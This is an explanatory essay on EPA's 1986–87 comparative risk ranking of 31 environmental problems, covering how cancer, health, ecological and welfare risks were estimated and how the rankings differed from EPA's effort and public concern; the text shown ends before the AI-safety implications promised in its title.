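# EPA's comparative risk projects, the gap between risks and priorities, and what they imply for AI safety

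## What problem was EPA trying to solve by comparing risks?

The United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which writes and enforces most national rules on pollution, has more duties than it can pay for, so somebody has to decide which problems come first. Comparative risk assessment informs that decision by judging different problems side by side by the harm each is likely to do. EPA staff first tried this across the agency's whole field in 1986 and published the results in EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987). The agency's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside scientists and other experts, reviewed that work in EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990). States and cities, facing the same problem, later made their own rankings. People who divide money and staff among the possible harms of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a version of it too.

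### Risk and how to measure it

An environmental risk is a possibility of harm to people's health, ecosystems, the economy or the quality of life. Risk assessment is the attempt to estimate that possibility. *Environmental Risk*, a 1987 issue of EPA's magazine, *EPA Journal*, described this as a scientific enterprise that works from "facts and assumptions". For a chemical that might cause cancer, assessors often begin with rats or mice that have received high doses. They convert the animal dose to a human one, extrapolate to the much lower doses people encounter in daily life, and then estimate how many people breathe, drink or eat the substance. Every step requires some guessing. EPA warned in its 1986 guidelines that cancer estimates made this way do not indicate the true risk.

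Risk management is the decision about what to do. At this stage EPA also considers cost, technical feasibility, the law and public concern. For example, when EPA decides whether a pesticide may stay on the market, it has to weigh the risks against the economic and social benefits of using it. EPA can therefore decide differently on two pesticides with the same assessed risk if farmers have a good substitute for only one of them.

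EPA staff also use different terms for different kinds of harm. Ecological risk is possible harm to ecosystems and species. Welfare risk is possible harm to things other than health or ecosystems, such as crops, buildings or visibility.

Even for a single kind of harm, the size of a risk can be measured in more than one way. Population risk is the expected number of cases across everyone exposed. Individual risk is the chance of harm to one exposed person, often the most exposed. As an invented example, suppose 50 million people drink water containing a trace of solvent that gives each of them a 1 in 100,000 chance of cancer. The expected number of cases is 50,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 500. Suppose also that 2,000 factory workers handle the same solvent and each has a 1 in 50 chance of cancer, which makes 40 expected cases. The water poses more than twelve times the population risk, but a worker's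 individual risk is 2,000 times that of someone who only drinks the water.

Arithmetic can't settle whether a small risk to many people is a larger problem than a high risk to a few. The cancer specialists in EPA's first comparison accepted that either might justify regulation, and they found real cases of high risk to a few. They estimated that applying pesticides caused about 100 cancers a year in a small group of people who all faced high individual risks.

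Another distinction is between residual risk, which remains with existing controls in place, and averted risk, which those controls prevent and which would return if the government dropped them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, then the General Accounting Office) audits federal programs for Congress. Its 1991 report *Environmental Protection* cites an EPA estimate that lead emissions to the air had fallen to 3 percent of what they would have been without controls. If harm rises in proportion to emissions (a simplification), the residual risk from lead is 3 percent of the risk without controls, and the averted risk is 97 percent. For nitrogen oxides, the same estimate gives 72 and 28 percent.

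Anyone who looked only at residual risk would think the lead problem was nearly solved. That view is reasonable when deciding where to spend extra money, but dangerous when deciding which program to cut, because most of the 97 could come back without the program.

### How EPA's agenda got made

When EPA opened in 1970, its priorities were obvious without a study. Soot and smoke hung over cities, and towns and factories put raw sewage and chemicals into rivers. By the mid-1980s, the problems were much less obvious. They included radon (a radioactive gas that can build up inside houses), acid rain, the buildup of carbon dioxide, and chemicals that might cause cancer or birth defects at barely detectable levels.

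*Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (Morgenstern, 1987), a paper for a conference of American and Chinese environmental lawyers, gives the fullest account of how the agency chose among these. The account deserves some caution because Richard Morgenstern directed EPA's Office of Policy Analysis, which ran the first comparison, so he had an interest in showing that the old way of setting priorities worked badly. However, GAO's auditors and the Science Advisory Board later described much the same thing.

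In the textbook version that Morgenstern began with, an agency would list every project it could undertake, rank them by what each would achieve, and work down the list until the money ran out. An official doing this would want to know the marginal risk reduction, which is the harm prevented by the next unit of money or effort spent on a problem. This can be small even where the total risk is large. Lee Thomas, then EPA's Administrator, told EPA Journal that the last five percent of pollution from a source is usually the hardest and most expensive to remove, and he wondered whether removing it was always worth it.

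EPA did nothing like this, and the first reason was the law. Congress had passed a separate statute for each environmental problem as it became obvious. Morgenstern counted nine major statutes and GAO counted "a dozen or so", since the total depends on which ones are considered major. An executive reorganization plan created EPA, so no single law gave it an overall mission, and its program offices grew up around the separate statutes.

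| Program office | Main laws | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Air and Radiation | Clean Air Act | Outdoor air quality |
| Water | Clean Water Act; Safe Drinking Water Act | Rivers, lakes and coastal waters; drinking water |
| Solid Waste and Emergency Response | Resource Conservation and Recovery Act; the 1980 "Superfund" law | Handling of hazardous waste; cleanup of abandoned waste sites and other releases |
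| Pesticides and Toxic Substances | Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act; Toxic Substances Control Act | Sale and use of pesticides; testing and restriction of other chemicals |

EPA's laws and programs did not fit together well. Some laws required the agency to compare costs with benefits, while others barred it from considering cost at all. A chemical in tap water could fall under three statutes. Terry Davies, of the Conservation Foundation, complained in EPA Journal that each program ignored the others, and that much of what passed for pollution control just moved the pollution somewhere else. Pollution in the Great Lakes crossed office lines. After years of work on controls for water pollution, scientists learned that pollutants were also falling into the lakes from the air.

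Congress also attached more deadlines and detailed instructions to its laws than EPA had the resources to carry out. According to Morgenstern, it gave the agency no guidance on which goals it could miss. Members held EPA to account for every missed goal, even if staff had been busy with something more important. Davies thought Congress and EPA were trapped in a cycle. Members believed the agency would delay unless they wrote detailed instructions, so they did, often without knowing much about what the work involved. When the agency then failed to deliver, this confirmed their suspicion, and they made the next law even more detailed.

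Private citizens and companies also pressed EPA about individual programs, and hardly anyone outside the agency had a reason to ask how the programs compared. A homeowner near an abandoned waste site did not care that other sites scored higher on EPA's hazard ranking. A plant manager did not like a new rule any better because it would prevent illness at a reasonable cost per case.

Morgenstern also lists an advantage that older programs had inside the agency. A program that had run for years had staff to defend it, as well as monitoring data, engineering studies and toxicology that its managers could use to argue for more money. A new problem had large uncertainties and hardly any data, so the case for funding it looked weak. Past spending had produced much of the evidence that officials would use to justify future spending, so a problem that nobody had studied could stay a low priority and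 remain unstudied.

The budget process did little to change this. Officials argued over whether a program's budget should rise slightly, stay level or fall slightly. They examined the projects that would be affected and left the much larger base alone. According to Morgenstern, they rarely compared programs to see which gave the better return. The agency's toxicologists, engineers and ecologists advised on individual regulations within their specialties, and senior managers seldom asked them broader questions.

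EPA had one tool for comparing different kinds of regulations. Its analysts typically calculated the cost per cancer case avoided for each proposed rule, and by holding new rules to a similar cutoff they could treat an air rule and a water rule alike. This was progress, but it covered only new rules and human health. It could not help anyone choose between a low risk of birth defects in future generations and a larger number of stomach illnesses now, or between fish kills in rivers and birds that fail to breed, because nobody had agreed on a common unit for these harms. Some observers thought the agency's growing skill at counting cancer cases had led it to neglect ecological damage, which it had no way to quantify.

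Much of the basic science was also missing. Thousands of potentially toxic chemicals were on the market, and toxicologists understood only several hundred of them. So even an agency free of statutes and lobbying would have struggled to draw up the textbook list.

Outside accounts offer some support for Morgenstern's. In *Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), a review of the agency's management, GAO urged EPA to rank its annual list of priorities, which EPA had left unranked, and to make more use of its power to move money between activities during the year. EPA officials were reluctant to move money because they did not want to annoy the congressional committees that controlled their funds. They also said that a transfer took six to eight months, which left little of the year to spend the money. The Science Advisory Board, in its 1990 report to EPA, called the agency "reactive" and found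 that its program offices had generally not asked which problems were more serious than others.

None of this proves that EPA was working on the wrong things. Congress is elected, and Morgenstern agreed that it should generally set the agency's agenda. But he thought EPA knew more than Congress about the science and about how laws work in practice, and that it should use this knowledge to argue for some goals over others. To do that, EPA would have needed some idea of the relative size of the problems.

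### More duties and no more money

The lack of any comparison of risks mattered less while EPA's budget was growing along with its responsibilities, but the budget stopped growing at the end of the 1970s. In constant 1982 dollars, GAO put EPA's operating budget at $1.7 billion in fiscal year 1979 and $1.0 billion in 1983, a cut of about two fifths. It did not return to $1.7 billion until 1991. These figures cover the programs where EPA did most of its regulatory work. They exclude Superfund and the grants for building sewage treatment plants and cleaning up leaking underground tanks, so EPA's total budget was larger.

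Congress kept adding to EPA's work. In 1984 it widened the agency's responsibility for hazardous waste and had it start a program for underground storage tanks. In 1986 it told EPA to regulate 83 specific contaminants in drinking water, set standards for dealing with asbestos in schools, and study asbestos in other public buildings.

When EPA chose a problem to regulate, it was also committing mostly other people's money, so a poor choice could cost the country much more than it cost the agency. Annual public and private spending on pollution control rose from $26 billion in 1972 to $85 billion in 1987, in 1986 dollars. EPA accounted for about 8 percent of the 1987 total, while private firms and households paid 63 percent and local governments paid 22 percent.

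In 1986 Thomas commissioned a comparison of all the major environmental problems that EPA might address. Frederick Allen, Morgenstern's associate director and a member of the task force that did the work, wrote in EPA Journal that the group was to compare the problems' residual risks, meaning the risks that remained "given existing levels of control". Thomas reasoned that, with limited resources, it "may be wise" to attend first to whatever poses the greatest risks to society. He did not expect a ranking to determine the budget, since the agency would still have to obey its statutes and consider costs and available technology.

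About 75 career managers and experts from every EPA program compared the risks. Their list included risks beyond those the law had assigned to the agency, such as consumer products, which were mainly another federal commission's responsibility, and indoor air pollution, over which EPA had no clear legal authority.

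## How did EPA staff rank 31 problems in 1987?

The participants formally began work in May 1986, after several months of planning, and worked for about nine months. Their reports are dated February 1987. Before ranking the problems, they had to decide what counted as a single problem.

EPA staff settled on 31 problem areas, which mostly followed the agency's existing programs and laws. Outdoor air pollution, for instance, became three areas. One covered the six "criteria" pollutants, common ones such as ozone and lead for which EPA sets national air-quality standards. Another covered hazardous air pollutants such as benzene, and the third covered the rest, such as odors. Morgenstern wrote that staff could have divided the field by pollutant, source or route of exposure instead. They followed program lines because EPA set priorities roughly along those lines, so an official who learned that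 pesticide residues posed a large risk would know which office to call. The drawback was that the areas overlapped. A solvent that leaked from a waste dump into someone's well could be a hazardous waste problem, a drinking water problem or both.

Four work groups each ranked the problems by one kind of harm: cancer, other damage to health, ecological damage or welfare losses. Nobody combined the four rankings or decided that one kind of harm mattered more than another.

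The groups also agreed not to consider how much it would cost to reduce a risk, or whether anyone knew how to do it. They were to ignore the benefits of the activity that caused the risk, and whether the law or the public called for EPA to act. They also set aside qualities that people care about in a risk, such as whether it is voluntary, familiar or fairly shared, so a cancer case counted the same whether the person had accepted the exposure in return for wages or had never heard of it.

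Morgenstern said that leaving out controllability kept the project manageable and made it less threatening to the participants, because the results would not include recommendations on where EPA should spend its money. The second reason was probably important, since the participants came from the programs that might lose funding. Because the ranking covered only residual risk, a low rank could mean that EPA was already working hard to contain a problem.

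Morgenstern described the method as "systematically generating informed judgments among agency experts". Staff had expected to do more analysis and less judging, but the data was worse than they had hoped.

### How the cancer group got its numbers

The cancer group had the easiest job, because EPA already had a standard way to estimate the number of cases. Its members copied figures from existing risk assessments onto data sheets for each problem area and did no new research. Program offices had done those assessments, usually to choose between versions of a particular regulation.

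The basic calculation multiplies a substance's potency by the amount each person takes in and by the number of people. Potency is the added chance of cancer from a lifetime's exposure to one unit of the substance. For formaldehyde, EPA used a potency of 1.3 in 100,000 for each microgram per cubic meter of air. If a million people breathe air with 10 micrograms per cubic meter all their lives, each has an added risk of 13 in 100,000. That makes 130 cases over their lifetimes, or about two a year over a 70-year lifespan.

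Most of the problems come from the potency figure, which for most substances was based on high-dose animal tests. Several curves may fit the results of such a test about equally well but give very different risks at the low doses people encounter, where nobody can measure the risk directly. EPA's assessors used a model in which risk at low doses is proportional to dose, so a thousandth of the dose carries a thousandth of the risk and no dose is completely safe. They had some biological grounds for this. If a chemical speeds up a process that already causes some cancers, a small extra dose should add risk roughly in proportion.

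The assessors used this model to calculate a plausible upper limit on the risk, not the most likely risk. Unless they had evidence to the contrary, they also assumed that people were as sensitive as the most sensitive animal species tested, and they usually counted benign tumors along with malignant ones. The true risk was therefore unlikely to be higher than their figure and could be much lower.

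This caution makes sense when EPA is deciding whether to restrict one chemical. It causes problems in a comparison, because the amount of caution varies from one problem area to the next. For indoor radon, the assessors had data on people. They used studies of miners, mostly in uranium mines, and estimated that each unit of exposure raised a miner's chance of lung cancer by 1 to 4 percent. They lowered this to between 0.6 and 2.4 percent for the general public, mainly because miners breathe harder at work. Combining these percentages with radon measurements from homes across the country gave 5,000 to 20,000 lung cancers a year. (Smoking also contributed to most of these cases, since radon and smoke together seem to do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.)

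The radon range was meant to bracket the real number of cases, while an estimate from animal data is closer to an upper limit. An estimate of 6,000 cases therefore means something different depending on which method produced it. The cancer group acknowledged that mixing the two kinds of data had probably biased its comparison, and that this was most likely to matter for radon.

### The cancer ranking and its arithmetic

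After reviewing the data sheets, the group's members sorted the problem areas into five broad categories by consensus and then put the areas within each category in order. They ranked mainly by population risk and noted where individual risks were also very high. These were the top nine:

| Rank | Problem area | Estimated cancers a year | Where the estimate came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tied) | Worker exposure to chemicals | About 250 | 4 substances out of more than 20,000 |
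| 1 (tied) | Indoor radon | 5,000–20,000 | Studies of miners; measurements in homes |
| 3 | Pesticide residues on food | About 6,000 | 7 pesticides, extrapolated to 200 |
| 4 (tied) | Indoor air pollution other than radon | 3,500–6,500 | Mostly other people's tobacco smoke |
| 4 (tied) | Consumer exposure to chemicals | 100–135 | 4 chemicals out of about 10,000 |
| 6 | Hazardous air pollutants | About 2,000 | 20 substances or groups of substances |
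| 7 | Depletion of the ozone layer | 10,000 extra deaths a year by 2100 | Projection of future skin cancers |
| 8 | Inactive hazardous waste sites | Just over 1,000 | 6 chemicals; 35 sites extrapolated to about 25,000 |
| 9 | Drinking water | 400–1,000 | 23 substances; surveys of public water systems |

The order clearly doesn't follow the estimates. Worker exposure tied for first with an estimate only one twentieth of the lowest figure for radon.

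The estimate for workers was the sum of 100 cases a year from formaldehyde, 90 from the solvent methylene chloride, 55 from asbestos and 10 from tetrachloroethylene, another solvent. The group chose these four because somebody had already estimated both their potency and workers' exposure to them. Workers might encounter more than 20,000 other substances, and nobody knew what fraction of those caused cancer.

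It was plausible to rank workers' risk level with radon's. The four substances averaged about 64 cases each. At that rate, about 80 substances, less than half a percent of the 20,000 substances, would cause 5,000 cases. The group also knew of estimates that work caused from a few percent to 20 percent of the nation's cancer deaths, and even a few percent would mean thousands of deaths a year.

However, the four substances could have been among the worst. Morgenstern described the same difficulty with hazardous air pollutants. EPA had fairly good data on about 30 of them and little or none on hundreds or even thousands of other candidates. The 30 might have been "the tip of the iceberg", or EPA might have studied the most dangerous ones first. The groups had to guess which was true, and the rank depended heavily on that guess.

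For pesticide residues on food, staff extrapolated explicitly:

1. They took seven pesticides with evidence of causing tumors and supposed that food carried the maximum legal residue of each. This gave an average of 100,000 cancers per pesticide over a lifetime.
2. They had found that people's actual intake of several such pesticides was about 50 times lower than this method implied. 100,000 ÷ 50 = 2,000.
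3. They spread these cases over a 70-year lifespan. 2,000 ÷ 70 is about 29 a year, which they rounded to 30.
4. About 200 of the 600 active ingredients used in farming had gone through adequate animal tests, and about 60 of those 200 looked like possible causes of cancer. Staff treated this as one third and applied it to all 600, which gave 200 pesticides. 30 × 200 = 6,000 cases a year.

The rounding has little effect, since the answer without it is about 5,100. The estimate depends much more on whether seven pesticides can represent 200, most of which nobody had identified. If the average for the seven was three times too high for the rest, the total would be about 2,000, the same as for hazardous air pollutants, and if it was three times too low, about 18,000, close to the top of the range for radon.

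For inactive hazardous waste sites, staff estimated the risk from six chemicals at 35 sites and extrapolated to about 25,000 sites. If they scaled up in simple proportion, each sampled site represented about 700 sites, and a national total of 1,000 cases a year came from fewer than two cases a year at the 35 sites combined. One unusually dirty site in the sample could have added hundreds of cases to the total.

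The group treated uncertainty differently for different problems. It put worker exposure at the top of the list partly because thousands of substances were untested, but it kept ozone depletion in the second category because the future was uncertain. Members wrote that ozone depletion would rank higher if the projections were right. The difference may be defensible, since workers were already inhaling chemicals and the ozone figure was for 2100. But the group offered no general rule for handling uncertainty, and it could not tell how differences in its confidence had biased the ranking.

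Some ranks further down the list were not based on any calculation. Sites for non-hazardous industrial waste came 14th because members thought they were worse than municipal dumps but not as bad as hazardous waste sites. "Other pesticide risks" came 12th with a figure of 150 cases, which members based loosely on a discussion of termite poisons.

Several members were very uneasy about giving each problem its own number, because this suggested that the ranking was more accurate than it was. Others thought it was acceptable if the report stated the uncertainty clearly. They compromised by printing the numbers within the broad categories and warning readers not to rely on small differences in rank. The group also wrote that different members might have reached somewhat different conclusions, though it did not expect dramatic changes. It said its ranking "cannot be defended purely on scientific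 grounds".

### How category boundaries moved the ranks

A problem's rank also depended on what the cancer group counted as part of it. The clearest case is the criteria air pollutants, which came 22nd of the 26 ranked problem areas. None of the six pollutants had "been adequately shown to cause cancer". But the particles in dirty air include some carcinogens, and so do the organic vapors that EPA controls because they help form ozone. EPA regulated both through its program for criteria pollutants, yet the cancer group counted the carcinogens under hazardous air pollutants, which came 6th. Members acknowledged that criteria pollutants would have ranked considerably higher if the group had counted those carcinogens as part of them.

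The criteria program's rank of 22nd is a badly misleading measure of what it did about cancer, because its rules covered carcinogens whose harm appeared in another row of the table.

Radiation other than radon ranked 11th, with 360 cases a year, two thirds of them from building materials. The group left out medical X-rays and natural background radiation, and wrote that this category would have ranked higher with them included.

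Inactive waste sites ranked above drinking water as a whole, even though most of the risk from those sites came from people drinking contaminated groundwater. This happened because the drinking water estimate used contaminants that surveyors had found in public water systems, while the waste site estimate was extrapolated from 35 sites. If the group had counted every source of groundwater contamination under drinking water, the drinking water estimate might have roughly doubled.

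Leaking storage tanks ranked 19th, with less than one case a year. The assessors assumed that people would protect themselves, for example by no longer drinking water that tasted bad. They did not assume this for any other problem area, so the assumption may partly explain the low rank.

Because the problems overlapped, the group could also count the same cancer twice. A chemical from a household product could appear under both consumer products and indoor air, where members noted "considerable double counting". To limit this, they gave no rank to wetlands or to estuaries and coastal waters. These did pose a cancer risk to people, but mostly through contaminated seafood, which the group had already counted under discharges to water.

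### Comparing a stained tooth with a poisoning

Cancer assessors treat all cancers as equivalent and add them up, but the non-cancer health group had to compare effects as different as mottled teeth from fluoride and death from pesticide poisoning.

Most EPA programs had never tried to count non-cancer cases. They set a "reference dose" that should cause no harm. Assessors often found it by taking a dose at which animals showed no ill effects and dividing by a safety factor. Suppose rats stay healthy on 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Dividing by 100 gives a reference dose of 0.1. Officials can then check whether people are getting more than 0.1, but they can't work out from the reference dose how many people will fall ill at 0.5, or how badly.

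The group therefore made up a scoring system, which EPA published with the ranking:

- The program offices picked three to six substances to represent each problem area, and estimated what share of the area's total risk those substances made up.
- The group scored each substance on the severity of its effects, the number of people exposed, and how their exposure compared with the reference dose. For the severity scores, a subcommittee of health scientists rated more than 100 effects by how seriously each threatened the person who suffered it.
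- Members combined the three scores in several different ways and scaled up from the chosen substances to the whole problem area.
- They sorted the problem areas into high, medium and low risk, and used their judgment to adjust the result.

The program offices completed this paperwork for 22 of the 31 areas. For some areas, including most of the waste sites, the group lacked data on individual substances, so it judged each area as a whole.

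Hazardous air pollutants, pesticide residues on food, worker exposure and consumer products ranked medium or high depending on the scaling formula. The group put all four in the high category, partly because it had examined so little of each. For pesticide residues, it had studied three pesticides out of perhaps 160 that might be a concern. It moved indoor radon down from high to medium. A model had suggested perhaps 200 serious genetic effects and birth defects a year, but members doubted the estimate and thought the effects were too closely related to cancer, which was another group's subject. In the cancer ranking, too, limited knowledge had raised some areas and lowered others.

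Some results would have surprised the public. Drinking water ranked high, mainly because of disinfection by-products, lead from pipes, and disease-causing organisms. Chemicals from waste dumps contributed little. Accidental releases of toxic chemicals also ranked high because they had killed and injured many people. Staff estimated that over a working lifetime, 8 in 10,000 workers in chemical plants and transport would die this way and 27 in 1,000 would be injured or fall ill. Perhaps 1 to 5 percent of the risk fell on anyone else. The cancer group had ranked accidental releases 25th because a brief exposure adds little to a person's cancer risk.

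The members of the non-cancer group called their rankings "the disciplined opinions of experts" but "still only opinions". They thought another group probably could not replicate the method, and that the rankings would not survive rigorous peer review or a court challenge. No outside expert had reviewed the rankings. Even so, members were "reasonably confident" that the problem areas had major differences and that they had captured those differences.

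They had some basis for this confidence, because the scores suggested that risks in one category were generally about a hundred times those in the category below. An estimate could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten without putting a typical problem in the wrong category. But four problem areas had changed category when members changed only the formula, so the gap between high and medium can't have been that wide everywhere.

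### Ranking damage to ecosystems and property

The ecological group had even fewer tools for measuring risk. Toxicologists can test a chemical on one species of fish, but they learn little from this about its effect on a lake, where one species may decline and another take its place, or the loss of one may disrupt all the others. The group had to consider damage from bulldozers and drainage as well as from chemicals.

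According to EPA's report on their work, they first cut the list to 22 problems by dropping five that posed little or no ecological risk, such as indoor air pollution, and combining or redefining others. A panel of outside scientists, convened by the Ecosystems Research Center at Cornell University, helped them organize the rest. The panel divided the natural world into 16 types of ecosystem and the causes of damage into 26 "stress agents", such as toxic organic chemicals in water. It also classified each agent by whether it could affect a local ecosystem, a region or the whole biosphere.

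For each problem, the members asked how much it changed the structure and function of ecosystems, whether the damage was reversible, and how long recovery would take. They decided not to quantify the answers. They also considered ranking ecosystems by fragility, but found that fragility depended on the threat. Wetlands seemed to tolerate chemical pollution better than lakes and streams, but were extremely vulnerable to physical destruction.

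The result was six groups of problems, in descending order of risk:

1. Depletion of the ozone layer; carbon dioxide and global warming
2. Physical alteration of aquatic habitats; mining and the extraction of oil and gas
3. Criteria air pollutants; discharges to water from pipes; runoff and other scattered sources of water pollution; pesticides
4. Toxic air pollutants
5. Contaminated sludge; inactive hazardous waste sites; municipal and industrial non-hazardous waste sites; accidental releases of toxic chemicals; oil spills; other groundwater contamination
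6. Radiation other than radon; active hazardous waste sites; underground storage tanks

Members were too uncertain about three more problems to rank them. They ranked ozone depletion and global warming highest because the effects could be severe, worldwide and perhaps irreversible. They thought scientists understood how ecosystems would respond to warming, but not how soon or how fast the warming would come.

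The groups were supposed to ignore how easily a risk could be controlled, but the ecological group cited difficulty of control when explaining its ranks. For the top two problems, it also cited the need for international cooperation. It is impossible to tell how much this affected the order, because those problems also had the widest and longest-lasting effects.

Members warned that in a process based on discussion, familiar issues "may tend to 'float to the top'" while less visible ones go unaddressed. They also thought the original list biased the results, because it mixed large problems with small ones and many problems overlapped. But they did not expect a more scientific analysis of the same problems to change the ranking much, except perhaps near the bottom.

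The welfare group could use existing methods, because economists can express damage to crops or buildings in dollars. According to Morgenstern, the problems that ranked high for both welfare and ecological harm but low on both health rankings included global warming, surface water pollution, physical alteration of aquatic habitats, and mining. Members of both the welfare and ecological groups felt that EPA had paid too little attention to their subjects compared with human health.

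### What changed from one ranking to another

No problem ranked high for all four kinds of harm, and none ranked low for all four. A selection of problem areas shows how much the health and ecological results differed:

| Problem area | Cancer | Other health effects | Ecological group (1 is highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker exposure to chemicals | 1st (tied) | High | Not ranked |
| Indoor radon | 1st (tied) | Medium | Not ranked |
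| Pesticide residues on food | 3rd | High | 3 (with other pesticide risks) |
| Depletion of the ozone layer | 7th | Medium | 1 |
| Inactive hazardous waste sites | 8th | Low | 5 |
| Criteria air pollutants | 22nd | High | 3 |
| Industrial discharges to surface water | 23rd | Low | 3 (with other discharges from pipes) |
| Global warming | No risk identified | Not ranked | 1 |

Morgenstern picked out four areas that ranked high on three of the four lists or at least medium on all of them: criteria air pollutants, ozone depletion, pesticide residues on food, and other pesticide risks such as runoff. Food residues are an odd inclusion, since it is hard to see how they damage an ecosystem. They may be there because the ecological group had ranked pesticides as a single problem.

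Morgenstern also used "low" for different situations in his summary. He listed global warming as low for both cancer and non-cancer health risks. The cancer group had found no known way for it to cause cancer. The non-cancer group had left it unranked because members thought the health risks were probably minimal and "virtually impossible to estimate". A reader could easily mistake the low rating for a finding that global warming would do people little harm, when nobody had tried to measure that harm.

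Better data would not have removed some of the differences between the rankings. Radon collects inside houses, where it can give people lung cancer but does little harm to forests, while draining a wetland may destroy an ecosystem without making anyone ill. To combine the rankings into a single list, someone would have had to decide how many cases of lung cancer a wetland was worth, which EPA's staff had agreed not to do.

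According to Morgenstern, many of the scientists were at first very disturbed by the leaps of judgment, but by the end the participants were satisfied with the process and the results. Their satisfaction is weak evidence that the rankings were right, because they had spent months persuading one another and had nothing independent to check them against. The non-cancer group also found that most of its members had known little about each other's programs, so they may often have had to rely on whichever colleague ran the program. Still, the participants trusted the broad differences in the rankings enough to compare them with EPA's own effort and with opinion polls, and the rankings did not match either very well.

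## Did EPA's priorities miss the largest risks, and was that a mistake?

Morgenstern reported that EPA's program priorities matched national opinion polls better than the staff's risk rankings did. A reporter for *Science* went further in 1990, writing that EPA was devoting vast resources to relatively small risks, such as hazardous waste, and almost ignoring the biggest ones, such as radon and climate change.

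The claim that EPA's effort did not match the risks is mostly right, although the evidence is rougher than it looks. It doesn't follow that EPA should have moved its money, because that depends on what the money would have achieved.

### Three lists side by side

The public's list came from polls that the Roper Organization conducted between 1984 and 1986. Allen published the results in EPA Journal as a ranking of 15 problems by public concern, next to a summary of the staff's conclusions. The main source on EPA's effort is Morgenstern, who named areas where a high risk received low effort and areas where a medium or low risk received high effort.

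| Problem area | Cancer rank (of 26) | Staff's overall rating | EPA's effort | Public concern (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive hazardous waste sites | 8th | Medium to low | High | 1st, as "chemical waste disposal" |
| Surface water pollution | 20th to 24th | High for ecosystems and welfare, low for health | High | 2nd |
| Accidental releases of toxic chemicals | 25th | Mixed, or medium to low | Low | 3rd, as "chemical plant accidents" |
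| Criteria air pollutants | 22nd | High to medium | Not rated | 4th, as "outdoor air pollution" |
| Worker exposure to chemicals | 1st (tied) | High for health | Low | 6th |
| Pesticide residues on food | 3rd | High to medium | Low | 7th |
| Indoor air pollution other than radon | 4th (tied) | High for health | Low | 10th |
| Consumer exposure to chemicals | 4th (tied) | High for health | Low | 11th |
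| Global warming | No risk identified | High for ecosystems and welfare, low for health | Low | 15th |
| Indoor radon | 1st (tied) | High for health | Low | Not listed |
| Leaking storage tanks | 19th | Medium to low | High | Not listed |

The effort column has the weakest evidence. Morgenstern didn't explain how he measured effort, and he gave no budget figures. GAO described EPA's priorities as those "reflected in its budget". Science reported that in 1987 EPA was spending several billion dollars on waste cleanup and several million on indoor air pollution and climate change. GAO put the cost of Superfund work that year much lower, at $683 million, partly because it spread capital costs over many years, but even that is roughly a hundred times "several million".

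Morgenstern also listed only the areas where EPA's effort didn't match the risk. His two lists have twelve entries in total, and he rated none of the other areas except surface water, so the lists can't show how closely effort followed risk across all 31 problems.

Some of the areas where EPA made little effort were also mainly another agency's job. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration regulated workplaces, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission dealt with household products. EPA's low effort on these problems therefore doesn't show that the federal government neglected them. Showing that would have required adding up what all the agencies were doing.

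The public and EPA's staff largely agreed on air and water. Surface water pollution ranked second in public concern, and staff rated it high for ecological and welfare damage. Outdoor air pollution ranked fourth, and staff put the criteria pollutants among the problems with the broadest risks. GAO's figures imply that in 1987 the country spent about $37 billion on controlling water pollution and $27 billion on air pollution, or three quarters of all its spending on pollution control. Companies, households and local governments spent most of this to comply with the rules, so it doesn't measure EPA's own effort. But most of the money went to problems that both the public and EPA's staff took seriously.

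The lists differ most on global warming, hazardous waste and problems inside buildings. EPA staff rated indoor air pollution and consumer products high for health risk, but the public ranked both near the bottom and EPA put little effort into them. Hazardous waste was near the top of the public's list and got a lot of EPA's effort, although staff rated its health risk lower.

Chemical accidents are an exception to the usual account that EPA's priorities followed public opinion. They ranked third in public concern, yet Morgenstern listed them among the problems that received little EPA effort. He also considered them a relatively high risk, while Allen, his deputy, grouped them with the medium and low risks. Each could cite a ranking in support, because the two health groups had disagreed about accidents.

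### Hazardous waste and radon

EPA's cancer ranking put inactive hazardous waste sites eighth of the 26 numbered problems, in the second of five risk categories, and the group noted that individual risks could be very high. Yet people often cite abandoned waste sites as the classic low risk that received too much money, and GAO gave hazardous waste sites as its example of a relatively low risk with extensive federal resources. The "medium to low" label came from informally averaging the sites' cancer rank with their low ranks for other health effects and ecological damage. Someone who cared mainly about cancer would have had good reason to keep the sites fairly high on the agenda, though below radon.

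The task force knew its results on hazardous waste would be controversial. Allen wrote that members double-checked the ranks of active and inactive sites because the public was so concerned about them. They concluded that some sites were very dangerous but relatively few people lived close enough to be directly affected.

The polls suggest that many respondents knew this. Of the people Roper interviewed, 76 percent called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" environmental problem, but only 36 percent were aware of toxic waste problems in their own communities, and 16 percent thought toxic waste was close enough to home to threaten their health. If these figures come from the same respondents, at least 60 percent considered the problem most serious without believing that toxic waste near home threatened their own health. Their concern didn't come only from overestimating the danger to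 themselves, although they may have overestimated the danger to others.

The published Roper list has no entry for radon, the usual example of a large risk that nobody worried about. The closest entries are indoor air pollution, which ranked 10th, and non-nuclear radiation, which ranked 14th. These rankings suggest that concern about radon was low, but they don't measure it.

The size of the radon risk was also disputed. An article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, criticized the studies of uranium miners behind the estimates. There were few good measurements of the miners' radon exposure in the 1950s, and the miners had also breathed mineral irritants that people don't encounter at home. If EPA's estimate had been ten times too high, radon would have caused 500 to 2,000 cancers a year, a range that includes the estimate of about 1,000 for inactive waste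 sites.

Later evidence supports EPA's view that household radon is dangerous. *Radon in Homes and Risk of Lung Cancer* (Darby et al., 2005) combined 13 European studies and found that the risk of lung cancer rose with the radon level in people's homes, so the case no longer depends on studies of miners.

### Did EPA follow public opinion?

GAO warned that the Roper ranking and EPA's ranking are "not directly comparable". One reason is that EPA and Roper divided up the problems differently. EPA's staff separated active waste sites from inactive ones and judged each by the harm that remained under existing controls. Roper's respondents reacted to "chemical waste disposal" as a whole, and nobody told them to ignore the harm that regulation was preventing. Someone who wanted EPA to keep controlling chemical waste could reasonably have called it a serious problem even if current controls worked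 well.

Allen also pointed out that experts tended to think about the total harm to the country, while members of the public more often thought about individuals. The public also cared about things EPA's staff had deliberately set aside, such as whether a risk was voluntary. So the public and the experts could have agreed on every fact about a problem and still ranked it differently.

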